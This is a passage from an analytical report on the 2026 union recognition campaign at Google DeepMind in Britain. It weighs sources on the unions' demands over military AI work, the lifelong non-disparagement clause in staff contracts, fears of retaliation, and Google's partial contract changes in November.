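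CWU members at the lab voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, and on 5 May 2026 they asked management to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite. Only people who had already joined the union could vote, so the 98% doesn't measure support among all staff. Neither the vote nor WIRED's later report shows how many members the unions have at DeepMind.

The campaign's demands go well beyond pay:

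- Google should stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI.
- An independent body should oversee ethics at the lab.
- Employees should be able to refuse particular projects on moral grounds.
- Google should give assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

Fortune reported the demand about the two militaries. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* covers the ethics body and the right of refusal. In ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine*, an unnamed DeepMind employee made the point about redundancies.

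The demand for an ethics body is closest to what Kirsch wanted. A right to refuse projects would let employees avoid work they object to, but Google could still give that work to someone else. The right would also be hard to apply to Gemini, because an engineer who improves a general-purpose model has no separate military project to refuse.

Google turned down the request on 19 May. A spokesperson said the company had declined voluntary recognition "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Google offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service.

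The spokesperson's description of the request left out ethics and military work. According to the employees Steinhorn interviewed, Google now argues that the law lets staff negotiate over holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. Google seems to be right about what statutory recognition covers, so the union would need another way to win a say over contracts and technologies.

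The talks did not satisfy the staff. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had left the talks to human resources, which treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a Google DeepMind spokesperson, said the company had "acted in good faith from the outset". Both accounts could be true, because Google could have attended every meeting and conceded nothing.

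On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles disputes over union recognition. They asked it to confirm that they have enough support to trigger a ballot, and Google would be legally required to accept the result. The organisers told colleagues they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed" and expected a vote in the coming months. On 1 December Steinhorn still said the vote was coming "soon" but gave no date.

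Steinhorn says the unions would represent 1,200 staff. WIRED reported roughly 1,000, in "product-focused roles", which leaves it unclear whether research scientists like Kirsch would be included. Steinhorn says the unions need only more votes for than against, though the organisers hope more than half the staff will vote. If exactly half of 1,200 eligible staff voted, just over 300 votes in favour would be enough. A union could win recognition with that result and still lack the support to threaten a strike.

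A strike, or a credible threat of one, would be the union's strongest leverage. Liguori, who took part in the campaign before she resigned, told Steinhorn that AI systems need continuous maintenance and that the labs "cannot afford strikes", though she added that a strike was not close. Current employees said that their skills are scarce and that management worries about losing people. These claims are plausible, but the employees and Liguori have an interest in making the union look powerful. Google also develops Gemini outside London, so a strike in London might slow the work without stopping it.

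*Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported on 2 November that Google would let a different union, Prospect, recruit staff at its British sites, including King's Cross in London. A new law had given unions a right to enter workplaces, so Google's decision is only weak evidence that it has become friendlier to unions.

### The ban on criticism

Some DeepMind employees in Britain have contracts with a non-disparagement clause that forbids them to criticise the company in public for the rest of their lives. Many had to sign it to get the job, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Google has not disclosed how many people the clause covers, and it is not public whether Kirsch's contract included it.

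Several reports call the non-disparagement clause an NDA, but a non-disclosure agreement protects secrets. It would stop an engineer from revealing how Google installs Gemini on a classified network, even to praise the work. A non-disparagement clause restricts criticism, so it can stop the same engineer from calling the contract shameful, even if everything they know about it comes from newspapers. Most of what Kirsch said in public was criticism of this kind. If the clause applied to him, he took a legal risk by giving the BBC his opinion, which makes it a little more likely that he meant it.

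British law limits such clauses by protecting workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing in the public interest, even after they leave. Radar Digital notes that the protection has specific conditions and doesn't cover all criticism. An engineer who reported evidence of a crime would probably have a good case, but one who said that governance was too weak might not, because weak governance can be legal. The clause therefore creates the most uncertainty about criticism like Kirsch's.

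According to Steinhorn, Liguori concluded from her own research that no other leading AI lab has such a restrictive clause. That is hard to check, since labs don't usually publish their employment contracts. Liguori also said that "criticism is not disparagement," meaning that Google could forbid malicious attacks without forbidding employees to disagree with it.

### Fear of retaliation

Liguori had always been ready for Google to fire her, but told Breese that "being sued by Google is different". An employee who loses a job at a leading AI lab can probably find another. A lawsuit from a company worth trillions of dollars could cost a former employee far more, even if the company lost. The clause can therefore deter people even if Google never sues, and none of the reports on it describes a case in which Google did.

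An unnamed employee told the Washington Post that if the clause could not be enforced, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". That is a guess about Google's motives. Company lawyers often include broad terms in standard contracts without any particular critic in mind. Whatever Google intended, staff who don't know whether a term is enforceable may still follow it.

וולמן reported in October that other DeepMind staff were afraid that voicing criticism would hurt their careers. An employee who spoke to WIRED about the union asked for anonymity for fear of a backlash. The dismissals after the 2024 protests gave these fears some basis, though Google says it forbids retaliation.

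Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) sets out the most detailed allegation of retaliation, made by a former DeepMind engineer who has not made his name public. He questioned Google's work for the Israeli military in internal forums, emails and flyers. He also helped organise a petition, signed by several hundred colleagues, to restore the 2018 ban on weapons and surveillance work. After that, meetings with human resources gave him the strong impression that Google discouraged such criticism. He is suing in an English employment tribunal for unfair dismissal, discrimination against his beliefs and mistreatment as a whistleblower.

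The campaign group Foxglove supports the engineer, and Google disputes his account. According to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*, Google concluded after meetings with a manager that he had resigned, which he denies. The two accounts also differ on whether his job ended in September or October 2025. The tribunal may have to settle whether Google dismissed him before it can decide why. Until it rules, the case helps show why colleagues might be afraid, but it is weaker evidence of how Google treats critics.

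Several employees criticised the company openly while they still worked there. Kirsch called the Pentagon deal shameful in April and stayed for about six more months, and no report mentions that Google disciplined him. Liguori spoke to Bloomberg by name. These cases suggest that Google did not punish every public critic, but employees with a work visa or a young family may have had more to lose than a senior researcher with other job offers, and might reasonably have kept quiet.

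### What Google changed in November

The Washington Post published the first-hand report on the clause on 3 November 2026. Liguori's interview with the BBC had prompted colleagues to check their own contracts. Dozens of DeepMind employees then joined an internal discussion about the clause, which some compared to George Orwell's *1984*. One unnamed employee told the Post that speaking out was often "the only way that people find out about the harms".

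Some employees seem to have learned only in October that they had signed the clause, which complicates the claim that it had kept DeepMind silent for years. It could not have deterred anyone who didn't know about it, and its effect on speech may even have grown for a few weeks after Liguori drew attention to it.

By the end of that week, Google had removed the section that extended the ban beyond the end of employment from the contracts it offers new hires. An executive had also told British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticise the company after leaving. A spokesperson told the Washington Post that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

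Reports differ on how strong an assurance the executive gave. Radar Digital writes that Google "does not apply" the restriction to former employees, which describes its practice. The A.V. Club writes that Google doesn't plan to enforce it, so it could change its mind later. In Breese's version, Google promises that it "will not" enforce it. The executive's exact wording would matter a great deal to a former employee who had to defend a lawsuit.

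Neither change clearly helps people who still work at Google. According to Radar Digital, the new contracts remove only the part of the ban that continued after employment, so new hires may still be unable to criticise Google while they work there. The assurance to existing staff covers them only after they leave. An employee who thinks one of Google's deals is dangerous would then have to raise it internally or resign, unless whistleblowing law protected them.

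Employees want Google to delete the clause from contracts they have already signed, and they have good reason to want more than an executive's word. A court might hold Google to its assurance if former employees had relied on it, but nobody would want to be the test case, and a later executive could take a different view. Kirsch similarly argued in June that staff should not have to depend on the good intentions of whoever is in charge.

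Steinhorn says that by 1 December Google was looking to amend the old contracts too, but doesn't say how far it had got. If Google does amend them, staff will have won most of what they asked for on this issue within about two months of Liguori's resignation. Breese credits her with helping to force the change, and Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026) says she inspired other employees to fight the clause. The order of events supports this for the assurance to staff, but is less clear for the new contracts, because Google said only that it had updated them recently.

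The concession was minor for Google compared with giving up a Pentagon contract, so it doesn't show that the same pressure would work on military deals. It also doesn't free former employees to reveal confidential information. Anyone who knows exactly what Google can see on the Pentagon's networks must still keep it secret, even though that information would best test Kirsch's claims about veto and visibility.

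### The employees who stayed

People who resign in protest are a poor sample of a workforce. They tend to hold the strongest objections, they may describe their old employer more harshly to justify leaving, and journalists look for them. But the clause may have silenced other critics, so counting public resignations could underestimate how many staff objected, even if those who spoke out were unusually angry.

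The anonymous sources may also be fewer than they seem. The Washington Post, WIRED and Steinhorn each relied on two unnamed DeepMind employees, who could be six different people or the same two organisers. Radar Digital, Wilkins and The A.V. Club all drew on the Washington Post's reporting, so their articles add no witnesses. The internal discussion, which dozens of staff joined, is better evidence that concern about the clause was fairly widespread, but it was about their contracts, and they may have disagreed about the Pentagon deals.

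Some critics stayed because they thought they could achieve more from inside. The employee who wrote for ZNetwork said Google's AI workers wanted to cure cancer rather than kill for the US and Israeli militaries, and supported the union as a way to influence how Google uses their work. Steinhorn's sources told her that researchers should organise before automation makes them easier to replace. Liguori said there was value in fighting from the inside, but she had found the mental strain too great.

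One of Steinhorn's sources, a DeepMind employee, also doubted Anthropic, which Kirsch had recommended to researchers for its governance. The employee thought Anthropic staff trusted their chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the company's mission even more blindly than staff at other AI companies trusted theirs. Some Anthropic employees were nevertheless becoming more open to a union, partly because they worried about corporate governance that would centralise power. This is an outsider's view of a competitor, but if it is right, Anthropic shares some of the dependence on trust that Kirsch criticised at Google.

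Google's management has publicly supported the military work. Jenn Crider, a Google spokeswoman, told the New York Times in April that the company was "proud" to provide AI for national security alongside other leading labs. Hewett said that Google had also listened to employees who opposed the union. He didn't say how many there were, and they might not support the Pentagon contract. An employee could dislike both the union and the contract, or could prefer to negotiate their own pay.

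Many employees probably support defence work, or don't mind it, but have never said so in public. They have little reason to contact a journalist, and those in London may not want to argue with the colleagues who handed out flyers. Their silence can't count as agreement with Kirsch or with Google. A union ballot would reach far more of them than any reporter has, but staff would be voting on whether to recognise the unions, and some would vote yes because they were worried about their jobs.
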